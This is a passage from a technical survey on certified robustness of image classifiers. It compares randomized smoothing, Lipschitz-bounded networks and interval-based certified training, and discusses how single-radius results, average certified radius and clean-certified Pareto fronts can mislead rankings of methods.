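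Other crossings are due to the ceiling. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, the classifier with σ = 0.50 is ahead of the one with σ = 1.00 at radius 1.5, by 29% to 26%. At radius 2.0 it has 0%, and the other has 19%. Its true robustness need not collapse between those radii, because the sampling procedure can't certify anything beyond 1.91. (The paper's summary table names σ = 0.50 as the best choice at radius 2.0, which must be a slip, since the 19% belongs to σ = 1.00. The clean accuracy that goes with it is therefore 44%, not 57%.)

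Noise levels, like radii, are hard to compare across datasets. An image with twice the resolution in each direction can tolerate twice the noise, because averaging each block of four pixels into one halves the noise. Cohen and colleagues use this to turn any smoothed classifier for small images into one for images with twice the resolution, with the same predictions and twice the certified radius.

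### Adding an attack radius

Training on noisy images alone involves no radius, but Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019) added one in *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers*. For each training image, they search within a Euclidean attack radius for a point where the smoothed classifier has a high loss, then train the base classifier on noisy copies of that point. Attacking the base classifier instead gives noticeably worse certificates, because the certificate applies to the smoothed classifier's vote, not to any single prediction. The attack radius is zero in the first epoch and grows linearly over the first ten epochs, a much shorter ramp-up than IBP needs.

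Salman and colleagues report that a larger attack radius lowers certified accuracy at small radii and raises it at large ones. For each attack radius, their plot shows the best certified accuracy at each certified radius over a grid of 80 settings, which includes all four noise levels σ. Part of each line's shape may therefore come from switching between noise levels. Their tables of individual classifiers remove this doubt. In the comparison here, σ is always 0.50 and the attack takes two steps towards the nearest misclassified point.

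| Attack radius | 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 1.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 65% | 41% | 23% | 9% | 5% |
| 0.25 | 64% | 46% | 30% | 15% | 10% |
| 0.5 | 63% | 47% | 30% | 19% | 14% |
| 1.0 | 57% | 46% | 33% | 23% | 18% |
| 2.0 | 47% | 41% | 35% | 26% | 23% |

(The first row describes the classifier of Cohen and colleagues and differs by up to two points from their own figures.)

Raising the attack radius from 0.25 to 2.0 lowers clean accuracy by 17 points and raises certified accuracy at radius 1.75 by 13 points. The curve becomes flatter, but the largest certifiable radius stays at 1.91 because σ has not changed. With an attack radius of 2.0, certified accuracy is still 23% just below that limit and then drops to zero.

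The attack radius thus resembles the training radius of the earlier sections more closely than σ does. Its effect also depends on the attack, because the radius has little influence if the attack rarely finds the damaging points inside it. With two steps of an ordinary gradient attack, the same increase in attack radius lowered clean accuracy by only three points and raised certified accuracy at radius 1.75 by two points.

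### Why too much noise shrinks the radii

Mohapatra, Ko and colleagues (2021), in *Hidden Cost of Randomized Smoothing*, tested whether σ should be as large as possible, as the formula for R might suggest. They used CIFAR-10 with noise levels up to 3, three times the full range of a pixel value.

| σ | Mean certified radius, correct images | Mean certified radius, all images | Accuracy on the worst class | Accuracy on the best class |
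|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 0.34 | 0.28 | 67.8% | 93.4% |
| 0.25 | 0.56 | 0.42 | 55.4% | 89.2% |
| 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.51 | 42.4% | 81.9% |
| 1.00 | 1.07 | 0.50 | 20.8% | 72.8% |
| 2.00 | 1.40 | 0.38 | 5.4% | 53.2% |
| 3.00 | 1.80 | 0.32 | 1.2% | 41.0% |

As σ increases, the classifier gets fewer images right, but those it does get right have larger certified radii. Dividing the mean radius over all images by the mean over correct ones gives a clean accuracy of about 64% at σ = 0.50 and 18% at σ = 3.00. The average certified radius over the whole test set therefore peaks at a σ between 0.5 and 1 and then falls. The accuracy loss is also uneven across classes, and at σ = 1.00 accuracy is 52 points lower on the worst class than on the best.

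Mohapatra and colleagues attribute the decline to shrinking decision regions. Suppose the base classifier assigns a class only to points inside a ball of radius ρ in d dimensions. Gaussian noise almost always has a length close to σ√d. Once σ√d exceeds ρ, most noisy copies of even the central point land outside the ball, and the class loses the vote at every input. For a ball of radius 1, this begins at σ = 0.651 in three dimensions and at 0.141 in fifty.

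All images with pixel values from 0 to 1 fit in a ball of radius √d/2. Mohapatra and colleagues conclude that a class whose region lies within that ball has no certifiable points once σ reaches 0.708, whatever the image size. (In high dimensions, the calculation above puts the limit closer to 0.5.) CIFAR-10 classifiers still certify many images at σ = 1, so their regions must extend far beyond the set of possible images. Training on noisy images extends them by labeling points well outside the normal pixel range. It enlarges some classes' regions more than others, and at high noise levels a few classes can crowd out the rest.

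### Different noise in training and certification

Interval-trained networks often benefit from a training radius above the test radius, but smoothed classifiers do not benefit from more noise in training than in certification. Cohen and colleagues kept the certification noise at σ = 0.50 and varied the training noise, and certified accuracy was lower whenever the two differed. Too little training noise seemed to do more harm than too much.

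The noise level σ determines which inputs the base classifier votes on. On CIFAR-10, noise with σ = 0.5 has a typical length of 28, almost fifteen times the largest radius certifiable at that noise level. Training only on clean images does not prepare a network for such noisy inputs. When Mohapatra and colleagues smoothed a network trained this way with σ = 0.25, its median accuracy over the ten classes fell from 91% to zero. A network trained with σ = 0.25 noise had at least 55% accuracy on every class.

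The mismatch matters less when the training noise is higher, presumably because a network that can classify very noisy images can usually classify less noisy ones too. But the higher noise also removes fine detail the network could have used. Any extra safety margin for new images has to come from another setting, such as the attack radius.

### What limits input-dependent noise

An image near a class boundary would benefit from low noise, and an image far from any boundary would benefit from high noise. Choosing σ separately for each input resembles using individual training radii, but σ is part of the smoothed classifier, so an adversary who changes the input may also change the noise. ACERT avoids this problem because it uses an image's own radius only during training, and the finished network applies the same function to every input.

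Súkeník, Kuvshinov and Günnemann (2022) worked out how much σ may vary. Suppose the classifier uses noise σ₀ at the original image and a lower level σ₁ at a perturbed one. In high dimensions, noise at a given level has an almost constant length, so the noisy copies of the two images lie in two thin shells of different radii. If the shells hardly overlap, the base classifier could assign the correct class on one and a wrong class on the other. The vote at the original image then gives no information about the vote at the perturbed one, however close the images are.

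The table shows the lowest ratio σ₁/σ₀ at which a certificate is still possible, for three values of the winning probability p.

| Dataset | p = 0.9 | p = 0.99 | p = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.946 | 0.924 | 0.908 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.973 | 0.961 | 0.953 |
| ImageNet | 0.997 | 0.995 | 0.994 |

With constant noise of σ = 0.5, a CIFAR-10 image with p = 0.999 has a certified radius of 1.5. With input-dependent noise, certifying a radius of 1 requires that σ fall by less than 5% anywhere within that distance. This limit is necessary but not sufficient, because it applies to images at almost no distance from each other, and a larger distance requires the values of σ to be even closer. The permitted variation shrinks in proportion to 1/√d, so it is about eight times smaller on ImageNet than on CIFAR-10.

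Súkeník and colleagues argue that the certificates from several earlier methods are not justified because those methods ignored this limit. Their own method restricts how fast σ can change, then checks the worst case over the possible perturbations. They describe it as only a partial remedy. Even unrelated test images can't use very different noise levels, because the permitted relative difference in σ also shrinks in proportion to 1/√d.

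### Margin divided by a constant

A function is L-Lipschitz if moving its input by a distance r never moves its output by more than Lr. Suppose a network's vector of logits is 1-Lipschitz in Euclidean length, and let m be the lead of the correct logit over its strongest rival. A perturbation of length r changes the logits by some vector v of length at most r. The lead over class j changes by v_y − v_j, where y is the correct class, and by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality this is at most √2 · r in size. The prediction therefore holds for every r below

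R = m/√2.

For an L-Lipschitz network with margin m, the certified radius is m/(√2 · L). Computing it takes one forward pass, with no sampling or search. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (Delattre, Caillon and colleagues, 2025) traces this use of the margin and Lipschitz constant to Tsuzuku and others (2018).

The two-input network from the first section is an example of how to find the constant. Its first layer stretches every distance by exactly √2, and a ReLU never increases a distance. A's lead, h₁ − 2h₂ − 0.2, changes by at most √5 times the change in the hidden values. The lead is therefore Lipschitz with constant √2 · √5 = √10. No further factor of √2 is needed because this constant applies to the lead itself.

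For the input (0.5, 0.4), where A leads by 0.5, the certified radius is 0.5/√10 = 0.158. This is exact, because the two classes tie at (0.55, 0.25), which is 0.158 away. For (0.4, 0.5), where the lead is 0.7, the formula gives 0.221, but the true distance to a tie is 0.285. The formula gives a smaller radius because it uses a single constant for the whole network, which has to cover the places where the lead changes fastest, and the lead changes more slowly around this input.

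In a deep network, this looseness can build up from layer to layer. Delattre and colleagues note that computing the exact Lipschitz constant is NP-hard and that multiplying the constants of the layers can give an arbitrarily loose bound. Many methods therefore limit the constant through the architecture or penalize large constants during training. This has a similar effect to the IBP loss, which also pushes a network towards weights for which an easily computed bound is accurate.

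### Offset and temperature as controls

An ordinary network can double its margins by doubling the weights of its last layer, which changes no true radius. A 1-Lipschitz network can't do this, so the scale of the loss starts to matter. Two settings control it. The temperature T divides all logits before the cross-entropy, and an offset subtracts a fixed amount from the correct logit. With two classes, the loss on an image with lead m is

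ln(1 + exp(−(m − offset)/T)).

Choosing the offset amounts to choosing a training radius. If a 1-Lipschitz network has a lead of m on an image, its guaranteed lead at radius e is m − √2 · e, so an offset of √2 · e applies the loss to that guaranteed lead. IBP training also applies the loss to a worst-case lead, which it computes with boxes, but the amount it subtracts varies from image to image, while the offset is the same for every image.

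The temperature T affects the accuracy-radius curve even when the loss contains no radius. At a very low T, only images that are misclassified or close to the boundary have a noticeable loss, so training mainly improves clean accuracy. At a very high T, the loss is nearly linear in the margin m, so training increases the average margin even if some images end up misclassified.

Two invented networks, each tested on ten inputs, show the effect. Network P has a lead of 0.3 on all ten, so its accuracy is 100% up to radius 0.21 and 0% beyond that. Network Q has a lead of 1.0 on eight inputs and −0.4 on two, so its accuracy is 80% up to radius 0.71.

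| Temperature | Offset | Equivalent radius | Mean loss of P | Mean loss of Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0 | 0 | **0.05** | 0.80 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.55 | **0.43** |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.35 | 2.13 | **1.81** |

Raising the temperature tenfold gives Q the lower training loss, and so does adding an offset of 0.5 at the low temperature. Training with plain cross-entropy may therefore favor quite different parts of the curve in two different papers. The example shows only the direction of each setting's effect. How much clean accuracy a real network loses depends on the data and on how flexible the architecture is under its Lipschitz limit.

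Randomized smoothing also produces a Lipschitz-bounded score, and it works with any base classifier. Salman and colleagues prove that Φ⁻¹(p) changes by at most r/σ when the input moves by r, so the score σΦ⁻¹(p) is 1-Lipschitz. With two classes, the certified radius equals this score. Each certificate requires thousands of evaluations and has a small probability of error.

### Comparison with interval-based training

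In all three families, training for larger radii tends to reduce accuracy at small ones, and certificates depend on bounds that may understate the true radius. An interval-trained network does not depend on its training radius after training, and any verifier may then certify it at any test radius. The offset and temperature of a Lipschitz-bounded network also matter only during training. The noise level σ, however, remains part of the smoothed classifier, so changing it changes the predictions and usually requires retraining the base classifier.

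The norm also limits the comparison. The ℓ∞ ball of radius 2/255 around a CIFAR-10 image fits inside a Euclidean ball of radius 0.435, so a certificate for the Euclidean ball also covers the ℓ∞ ball. Salman and colleagues used this to reach 68.2% certified accuracy at 2/255 with 86.2% clean accuracy. The MTL-IBP network in *CTBENCH* has 64.41% certified accuracy and 78.82% clean accuracy. The smoothed classifier was the best of all those Salman and colleagues trained, some of which used additional images, and its certificates hold only with high probability.

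At 8/255 the ranking reverses. The Euclidean ball that encloses the ℓ∞ ball has a radius of 1.74, and the best smoothed classifiers of Salman and colleagues have certified accuracies of 30% at radius 1.5 and 25% at 1.75. The MTL-IBP network trained for 8/255 reaches 35.41%. Certifying the whole Euclidean ball requires far more robustness than the ℓ∞ test does, and at the larger radius the smoothed classifiers don't have enough extra robustness to make up the difference.

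## What one test radius or one average hides

Smoothed classifiers beat interval-trained networks at a test radius of 2/255 but lose to them at 8/255. Rankings reverse like this whenever two accuracy-radius curves cross. A result at one test radius gives a single point on each curve, and the average certified radius gives the area under each curve, so neither number shows where the curves cross.

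### A theorem about crossings

Risse and colleagues prove that two curves can cross in almost any pattern. Choose any two finite sets of positive radii, S and T, with no radius in common. Some data distribution and some pair of classifiers then exist for which one classifier has the lower robust error at every radius in S and the other has the lower robust error at every radius in T. (Robust error is the share of inputs that a classifier gets wrong for at least one perturbation within the radius.)

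For S = {0.1} and T = {0.2}, five inputs on a line are enough for the construction. Class A has one input at −0.25 and two at −0.6, and class B has two at 0.35. Classifier P switches from predicting A to predicting B at −0.2, and classifier Q switches at 0.2. Every class A input is to the left of both boundaries and every class B input is to the right, so both classifiers are correct on all five inputs at radius zero.

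| Classifier | Inputs closest to its boundary | Robust error at 0.1 | Robust error at 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | one at distance 0.05, two at 0.4 | 20% | 20% |
| Q | two at distance 0.15, one at 0.45 | 0% | 40% |

Q is better at radius 0.1 and P at radius 0.2. If the pair at −0.6 were moved to −0.45, Q would be ahead again at radius 0.3, because P would lose three inputs and Q only two. The proof handles longer lists of radii by adding pairs on alternate sides and moving the boundaries further apart.

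The theorem doesn't establish how often real networks behave like this, since the proof constructs data to produce the behavior. Large leads are also harder to reverse than small ones. Curves never rise, so a classifier that leads by 10 points at one radius and trails by 10 at a larger one must lose at least 20 points between those radii. Two curves can lose at most 200 points in total, so 10-point leads can reverse at most ten times. One-point leads, which are common in certified training, could reverse a hundred times.

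### Reversals among trained networks

Risse and colleagues also attacked five published small convolutional networks for CIFAR-10 at three radii. One was trained with COAP, Wong and Kolter's certified method. The two margin methods push decision boundaries away from the training images. One combines this with adversarial training, and the other does it for several norms at once. The table gives the networks' robust errors.

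| Training method | Error at 1/255 | Error at 4/255 | Error at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 60% | 99% | 100% |
| Adversarial training | **38%** | 68% | 92% |
| COAP | 43% | **57%** | **73%** |
| Margin and adversarial training | 42% | 63% | 84% |
| Margin in several norms | 54% | 74% | 91% |

Adversarial training is the best method at 1/255 and the worst of the four robust ones at 8/255. By linear interpolation between the measured values, it falls behind COAP at about 1.9/255. A comparison at the usual 2/255 would therefore have shown the two as nearly equal, although COAP leads by 11 points at 4/255 and 19 at 8/255.

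These curves come from attacks, not certificates, so the true errors may be higher. The methods could also rank differently on certified error. Verifiers often fail on adversarially trained networks, while COAP trains a network to be verifiable, so COAP might have the lowest certified error at all three radii.

The ranking of methods by certified accuracy can also reverse between radii. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* compares its method, AD-CERT, with SortNet, a network with a Lipschitz constant of 1 by design. AD-CERT combines the IBP loss with a term that makes the network imitate an adversarially trained one. It has higher certified accuracy than SortNet at 2/255 (65.08% to 56.94%) but lower at 8/255 (35.84% to 40.39%). Each figure comes from a network trained for that radius, so the reversal is between methods and doesn't show that any two networks' curves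 cross.

A test radius on a steep part of the curve can also make similar networks look very different. Le and Cao (2026), in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, trained ten small MNIST networks that differed only in their random seeds. They used no robust training and stopped each run at 99.4% clean accuracy. On 100 test images, a complete verifier certified an average of 81.6% at radius 0.006, 54.3% at 0.007 and 22.3% at 0.008. At 0.007, the standard deviation across seeds was 28.9 percentage points.

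The average curve falls by about 30 points for every 0.001 of radius, so this variation is equivalent to shifting the curve sideways by roughly 0.001, or a quarter of a brightness level. Le and Cao point out that the standard deviation exceeds the improvements claimed in eleven papers on certified robustness. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because networks from certified training vary much less. When Kaulen and colleagues retrained their networks, the standard deviation was at most half a point.

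### What papers report

Göpfert and colleagues proposed in 2019 plotting robust error against the radius instead of reporting it at only one radius. A year later, Risse and colleagues checked 22 papers on adversarial robustness from three recent conferences. Twelve gave results at a single radius, five at a few radii and five over a wide range. Three of the five papers that covered a wide range analysed randomized smoothing, which yields the whole curve anyway.

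Certified training papers from 2026 usually report results at more than one radius, but they train a separate network for each. The AD-CERT paper does this at the customary radii, as do Kaulen and colleagues. The papers still report only clean accuracy and one certified accuracy for each network.

*Veriphi* (2026) is an exception. It tests the same networks at five radii, up to 0.1 on MNIST and 0.008 on CIFAR-10, using CROWN and two refinements of it on 512 random test images per radius, with a limit of 60 seconds each. The largest CIFAR-10 radius is about 2/255, so the curves don't reach 8/255. With 512 images, sampling error alone has a standard deviation of up to 2.2 percentage points. Among papers on smoothing, *RRISE* (2026) reports the distribution of certified radii as well as averages.

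### Why one radius, and how to add more cheaply

A single test radius is enough when the application determines that radius. For example, if a sensor's error never exceeds a known limit, certified accuracy beyond that limit has no practical value. Using the same radii across papers also lets researchers compare a new method with published results without certifying the old networks again.

The main obstacle to reporting more radii is the amount of computation that complete verification takes. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026), the report on the latest annual contest for verifiers, describes six MTL-IBP networks, each certified on 10,000 images at its own radius only. With a limit of 1,000 seconds per image, 2,994 of the 60,000 cases timed out, using 832 hours of computation without producing a certificate.

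*Robustness Distributions in Neural Network Verification* (Bosman, Hoos and van Rijn) analyses verified robustness by finding a critical radius for each input, which gives the whole accuracy-radius curve. However, complete verification took so much computation for some CIFAR-10 and German Traffic Signs networks that it limited the precision of these radii.

Much of the work at a second radius is unnecessary, because certificates also hold at smaller radii and successful attacks also work at larger ones. The MTL-IBP network for 2/255 in *CTBENCH* has 78.82% clean accuracy, 67.69% accuracy under attack and 64.41% certified accuracy. To add a result at 1/255, a verifier needs to examine only the 1,441 images that the network classifies correctly but that have no certificate at 2/255. At 4/255, it can skip the 3,231 images that the network misclassifies with or without an attack at 2/255, but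 it must still examine the other 6,769. Extending the curve to larger radii therefore takes more computation than filling it in at smaller ones.

Shorter time limits also make it easier to test more radii. A 100-second limit cut the time Kaulen and colleagues needed for their SABR networks at 2/255 from 1,585 hours to 227, and it left their rankings unchanged. If other radii take a similar amount of time, 1,585 hours would be enough for about seven.

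Running CROWN and an attack at many radii, and a complete verifier at only one or two, takes even less compute. The true curve lies between the certified and attacked curves. This works well for networks trained for 8/255, where CROWN finds nearly all the certificates that branch and bound does. For an MTL-IBP network at 2/255, CROWN's certified accuracy can be about 12 points lower than branch and bound's, a larger gap than most differences between methods.

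### A constant classifier with a large average

Reporting the average certified radius (ACR) instead of accuracy at one test radius still involves a choice, because ACR gives every radius equal weight. Dividing ACR by the largest radius considered gives the expected certified accuracy when the perturbation size is equally likely to be any value up to that maximum. Few applications fit this assumption, since small perturbations are usually more common than large ones.

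ACR has still strongly influenced research on smoothing. Sun and colleagues surveyed 13 papers from major conferences between 2020 and 2024. Ten adapted the base network and claimed the best results so far, and seven of these ten based the claim on ACR even though they did not lead at every radius. The measure remains in use. *Robust Knowledge Graph Embedding via Denoising* (2025) adopts ACR divided by the noise level σ, and *Higher-Order Certified Robustness for Regression* (2026) chooses σ for each method mainly by the area under its certified accuracy curve.

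A constant classifier, which predicts the same class for every input, shows what can go wrong. All N noisy copies of an input get the same class, so its certified radius reaches the ceiling of the sampling procedure, σΦ⁻¹(α^(1/N)), where α is the permitted error probability. On ten equally common classes the classifier is right for one input in ten, so

ACR = 0.1 · σ · Φ⁻¹(α^(1/N)).

With the usual N = 100,000 and α = 0.001, this is 0.38σ. Sun and colleagues prove that a large enough N raises the average above any chosen value. Raising it that way takes an enormous amount of sampling, though. At σ = 1, a network trained on noisy CIFAR-10 images has an ACR of 0.534, and the constant classifier would need about 150 million copies per image to match it. (The formula for N in the proof is upside down. For a target average M and ten classes, N must exceed ln α / ln Φ(10M/σ).)

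Raising σ is a far easier way to increase a constant classifier's average certified radius, because noise doesn't affect its predictions. At σ = 3, its average is 1.14 with only 100,000 noisy copies. Mohapatra and colleagues' trained classifier averages 0.32 at that noise level, and the highest CIFAR-10 average that Sun and colleagues report is 0.844, at σ = 1. Dividing the average by σ removes the advantage of raising the noise level. The constant classifier then scores 0.38 at every σ, below every trained CIFAR-10 network in their comparison.

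The number of copies can also change the ranking. Sun and colleagues compare a constant classifier on two equally common classes with a classifier that gets every input right and whose winning class has probability p = 0.9 under noise. They set σ = 1 and α = 0.001. The last row extends their calculation to the usual number of copies.

| Noisy copies | ACR of the constant classifier | ACR with p = 0.9 on every input |
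|---|---|---|
| 50 | **0.565** | 0.544 |
| 100 | 0.750 | **0.756** |
| 200 | **0.913** | 0.909 |
| 100,000 | **1.906** | 1.265 |

Beyond 200 copies the constant classifier always wins, even though it misclassifies half the inputs and its competitor misclassifies none.

### Easy inputs and discarded images

The same formula makes easy inputs dominate the average. Raising p from 0.99 to 0.999 adds 0.76σ to an input's certified radius. On a difficult input, p would have to rise from 0 to 0.78 to add as much, because the radius stays at zero until p passes one half. The slope of the radius with respect to p is 2.5σ at p = 0.5 but more than 3,000σ near the sampling ceiling.

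To test whether this bias could explain recent progress, Sun and colleagues built a training method that favours easy images. Partway through training on CIFAR-10, they discarded every image for which the base network correctly classified less than 40% or 50% of noisy copies, depending on σ. At σ = 0.5, this left 80% of the images. They also sampled images with large certified radii more often, and replaced some of the random noise with noise of the same length that made the network misclassify them. The table gives certified accuracy in per cent at σ = 0.5, with CAT-RS as the best earlier method.

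| Training | ACR | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 0.562 | **68.7** | 57.6 | 45.7 | 34.0 | 23.7 | 9.4 |
| Random noise, hard images discarded | 0.627 | 68.4 | **59.4** | 49.5 | 39.4 | 29.0 | 13.0 |
| CAT-RS | 0.757 | 62.3 | 56.8 | **50.5** | **44.6** | 38.5 | 27.1 |
| All three changes | **0.760** | 59.3 | 54.8 | 49.6 | 44.4 | **38.9** | **29.0** |

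The combined method has the highest ACR and the lowest clean accuracy. Its certified accuracy is lower than that of CAT-RS at radii up to 0.75 and higher from 1.0, but this reversal can't be seen from their ACRs, which are almost identical. The combined method also had the highest reported ACR at the two other noise levels. Over three repeated runs, however, its mean ACR at σ = 0.25 was 0.561, just below the 0.562 of CAT-RS, so only its lead at σ = 1 (0.843 to 0.815) is clear.

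At σ = 0.5, discarding the hard images lowered clean accuracy by only 0.3 points and raised certified accuracy at every other radius in the table. Most of the loss of clean accuracy at this noise level came from the other changes, especially the adversarial noise. At σ = 1, where only 58% of the images remained, discarding alone lowered clean accuracy from 51.5% to 46.8%. The experiment shows that a method can reach the top of the ACR ranking while ignoring many of its training images. Earlier gains weren't necessarily worthless, and Sun and colleagues agree that the gains at large radii are real.

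They suggest reporting how p is distributed over the test inputs, measured with many noisy copies, instead of the average. For each level from 0.5 to 1, the distribution gives the share of inputs whose p is at least that high. If one classifier has a larger share than another at every level, it is the better one at the same σ for any number of copies.

Readers can also use this distribution to compute certified accuracy for fewer copies without rerunning the network. For example, with 100 copies and α = 0.01, p must be at least about 0.81 to certify a radius of 0.5 at σ = 1. The combined method reaches this on 31.6% of test images, compared with a certified accuracy of 36.5% at the same radius with 100,000 copies.

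At a fixed noise level and number of copies, the distribution of p contains the same information as the accuracy-radius curve, so two distributions can cross too. Sun and colleagues also suggest reporting the best certified accuracy over all noise levels at each radius. This accuracy-radius frontier suits a user who knows the radius in advance.

### Averages for interval-trained networks

Work on interval-trained networks usually avoids the constant-classifier problem by limiting the radius. Nurlanov and colleagues stop at 8.8/255 on CIFAR-10 and divide the average radius by that cap. A constant classifier then scores 10%, far below ACERT's 41.80%, and on the 200 classes of Tiny ImageNet it scores 0.5%. Only the cap keeps the constant classifier's score this low. If the cap were 1, the full range of a pixel value, its average radius on CIFAR-10 would be 25.5/255. ACERT's average is about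 3.7/255 under the 8.8/255 cap and would rise somewhat with a higher one.

Easy images have less influence here, because an image certified at the cap can't add any more and no probability close to 1 magnifies small gains. But the average still lets a few large radii outweigh many small ones. A network that certifies a quarter of the images at 8.8/255 and misclassifies the rest scores 25%. One that certifies every image up to 2/255 and none beyond scores only 23%. (The ART score reverses this order because it also rewards clean accuracy.)

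Certified accuracy also depends on the verifier and its time limit, just as it depends on the number of noisy copies. The VNN-COMP 2026 report includes two CIFAR-10 networks of different widths, both trained for 2/255. The narrower one has 66.04% certified accuracy with 6.58% of cases unresolved, and the wider one has 60.28% with 14.33% unresolved. With unlimited time, certified accuracy could therefore be anywhere from 66.04% to 72.62% for the narrower network and from 60.28% to 74.61% for the wider one. The wider network may be more robust, and an average over many radii would include a similar uncertainty at each radius.

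## Clean and certified accuracy traded off at a fixed test radius

Even at a fixed test radius, a single number isn't enough to rank training methods, because most methods can raise certified accuracy at that radius by lowering clean accuracy, or the reverse. A clean-certified front shows this trade-off by plotting clean accuracy against certified accuracy at one test radius, with a separately trained network at each point. An accuracy-radius curve shows one network's accuracy at all radii. The network's point on the front combines two values from that curve, its clean accuracy at radius zero and its certified accuracy at the test radius.

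### Dominance

A configuration is a complete choice of training settings. One configuration dominates another if both its accuracies are at least as high and at least one is higher. Here are three configurations for training with IBP on CIFAR-10 at a test radius of 2/255:

1. 66.84% clean and 52.85% certified accuracy, from *Fast Certified Robust Training with Short Warmup*
2. 71.40% clean and 55.54% certified accuracy, from the search by Kaulen and colleagues
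3. 69.18% clean and 55.99% certified accuracy, from the same search

Configurations 2 and 3 both dominate configuration 1. Configuration 2 has higher clean accuracy and configuration 3 has higher certified accuracy, so neither dominates the other, and the two form the Pareto front of this small set. A researcher who looks only at certified accuracy would pick configuration 3, and one who adds the two accuracies would pick configuration 2.

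Varying one setting can produce networks that are not on the Pareto front. When De Palma and colleagues lowered α, the weight on the IBP loss in MTL-IBP, clean accuracy rose steadily, while certified accuracy under branch and bound could first rise and then fall. In that case, networks with α above the value where certified accuracy peaks are worse on both measures than the network at the peak, so only that network and those with smaller α can belong to the front.

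### The design of the 2026 search

Kaulen and colleagues presented their study at ICML 2026, a major machine-learning conference. They compared IBP, CROWN-IBP, SABR and MTL-IBP, using the same seven-layer network for all four in the main experiments. For each method and test radius, they proceeded as follows:

1. Search over 12 to 14 training settings at once, including the learning rate, the optimizer, the ramp-up length, the training radius and the method's own trade-off settings. Each search trains 100 networks, and three searches with different random seeds give 300.
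2. Estimate each network's certified accuracy with IBP, CROWN-IBP and CROWN, running the slower verifiers only on images that the faster ones cannot certify.
3. Merge the fronts of the three searches and remove configurations with nearly identical results.
4. Run a complete verifier, αβ-CROWN, on the remaining networks with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image, and build the final front from those certified accuracies.

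The search in step 1 is a multi-objective Bayesian optimization. It starts with ten random configurations and fits one statistical model to the clean accuracies and another to the certified accuracies. For any untried configuration, the models predict both accuracies and estimate how uncertain those predictions are. The search then trains the configuration with the largest expected improvement to the front.

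It measures improvement by the hypervolume, which is the area of the region that the front dominates. With accuracies written as fractions, configurations 2 and 3 above dominate an area of 0.400. A network with 75.26% clean and 54.29% certified accuracy would add a strip 0.0386 wide and 0.5429 high, which increases the area by 0.021. Configuration 1 would add nothing because it already lies inside the dominated region.

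Kaulen and colleagues also set minimum accuracies so that the search would not concentrate on networks with high clean accuracy and almost no certificates. On CIFAR-10, a network needed at least 60% clean and 40% certified accuracy at 2/255, and at least 40% clean and 25% certified accuracy at 8/255. On Tiny ImageNet, the minimums were 20% clean and 15% certified accuracy.

### Rankings along the fronts

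The next table lists the two ends of each front. Each pair gives clean accuracy and then certified accuracy, in per cent.

| Test radius | End of the front | IBP | CROWN-IBP | SABR | MTL-IBP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Highest clean | 75.26, 54.29 | 79.49, 54.13 | 83.10, 60.03 | 81.54, 62.82 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Highest certified | 69.18, 55.99 | 76.33, 60.94 | 79.90, 64.49 | 79.10, 64.61 |
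| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Highest clean | 62.20, 28.33 | 61.43, 28.72 | 59.12, 28.68 | 58.82, 32.55 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Highest certified | 50.98, 35.35 | 49.73, 34.78 | 54.93, 34.96 | 51.87, 35.74 |
| Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 | Highest clean | 34.24, 20.79 | 32.38, 20.71 | 42.27, 23.13 | 39.80, 30.45 |
| Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 | Highest certified | 31.92, 21.82 | 30.82, 22.20 | 40.61, 28.86 | 39.75, 30.67 |

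At 2/255, the choice of method matters a great deal. The CROWN-IBP network with 76.33% clean accuracy dominates all the IBP networks listed, and is itself dominated by a SABR network from the middle of SABR's front (81.96% clean, 64.11% certified). Moving from this SABR network to the one with the highest certified accuracy lowers clean accuracy by 2.1 points and raises certified accuracy by only 0.4 points, so tuning for certified accuracy alone would be a poor choice for most uses.

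Kaulen and colleagues conclude that SABR is best for high clean accuracy and MTL-IBP for high certified accuracy. The evidence is stronger on Tiny ImageNet, where MTL-IBP's best certified accuracy is 1.8 points above SABR's and SABR's best clean accuracy is 2.5 points above MTL-IBP's. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, MTL-IBP leads in certified accuracy by only 0.12 points. Kaulen and colleagues count a difference from earlier results only if it exceeds half a point, and by that standard this lead is too small to support a ranking.

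At 8/255, the four methods' highest certified accuracies lie within one percentage point of each other, and all four methods appear on the combined front. The older methods make up the end of the front with the highest clean accuracy, where IBP reaches 62.20%. On MNIST at radius 0.3, IBP, SABR and MTL-IBP are even closer, and IBP has the highest certified accuracy of the three, at 94.00%.

Kaulen and colleagues' inference that progress at large radii has stalled applies only to IBP-based training. SortNet, the Lipschitz-bounded network from the previous section, has 54.84% clean and 40.39% certified accuracy at 8/255. These are 3.0 and 4.7 points higher, respectively, than the accuracies of the MTL-IBP network with the highest certified accuracy.

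### What retuning changed

SABR improved the most over its results in *CTBENCH*, the benchmark by Mao and colleagues, gaining 11.5 points of clean accuracy and 6.5 points of certified accuracy on Tiny ImageNet. On CIFAR-10, CROWN-IBP gained the most, at 2/255. *CTBENCH* reports 67.60% clean and 57.11% certified accuracy for it, while the search found a network with 76.33% and 60.94%. The gain in clean accuracy is almost nine points over the benchmark, but closer to five over the original CROWN-IBP network, which had 71.52%.

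This gain could come from dropping loss fusion as well as from tuning. Loss fusion is a shortcut that bounds the training loss directly instead of bounding the correct class's lead over every other class. It cuts computation about tenfold when there are ten classes. The benchmark used it, but Kaulen and colleagues left it out on CIFAR-10 because that generally gave better results.

The range of weights searched also matters. Mao and colleagues tried weights between 0.7 and 1 on the robust loss, with the remainder on the clean loss, and chose 1 for CROWN-IBP. The retuned network has a final weight of about 0.37 on the certified loss. Most of the IBP networks listed from the new search also have final weights below 0.7, so they were outside the range of the older grid.

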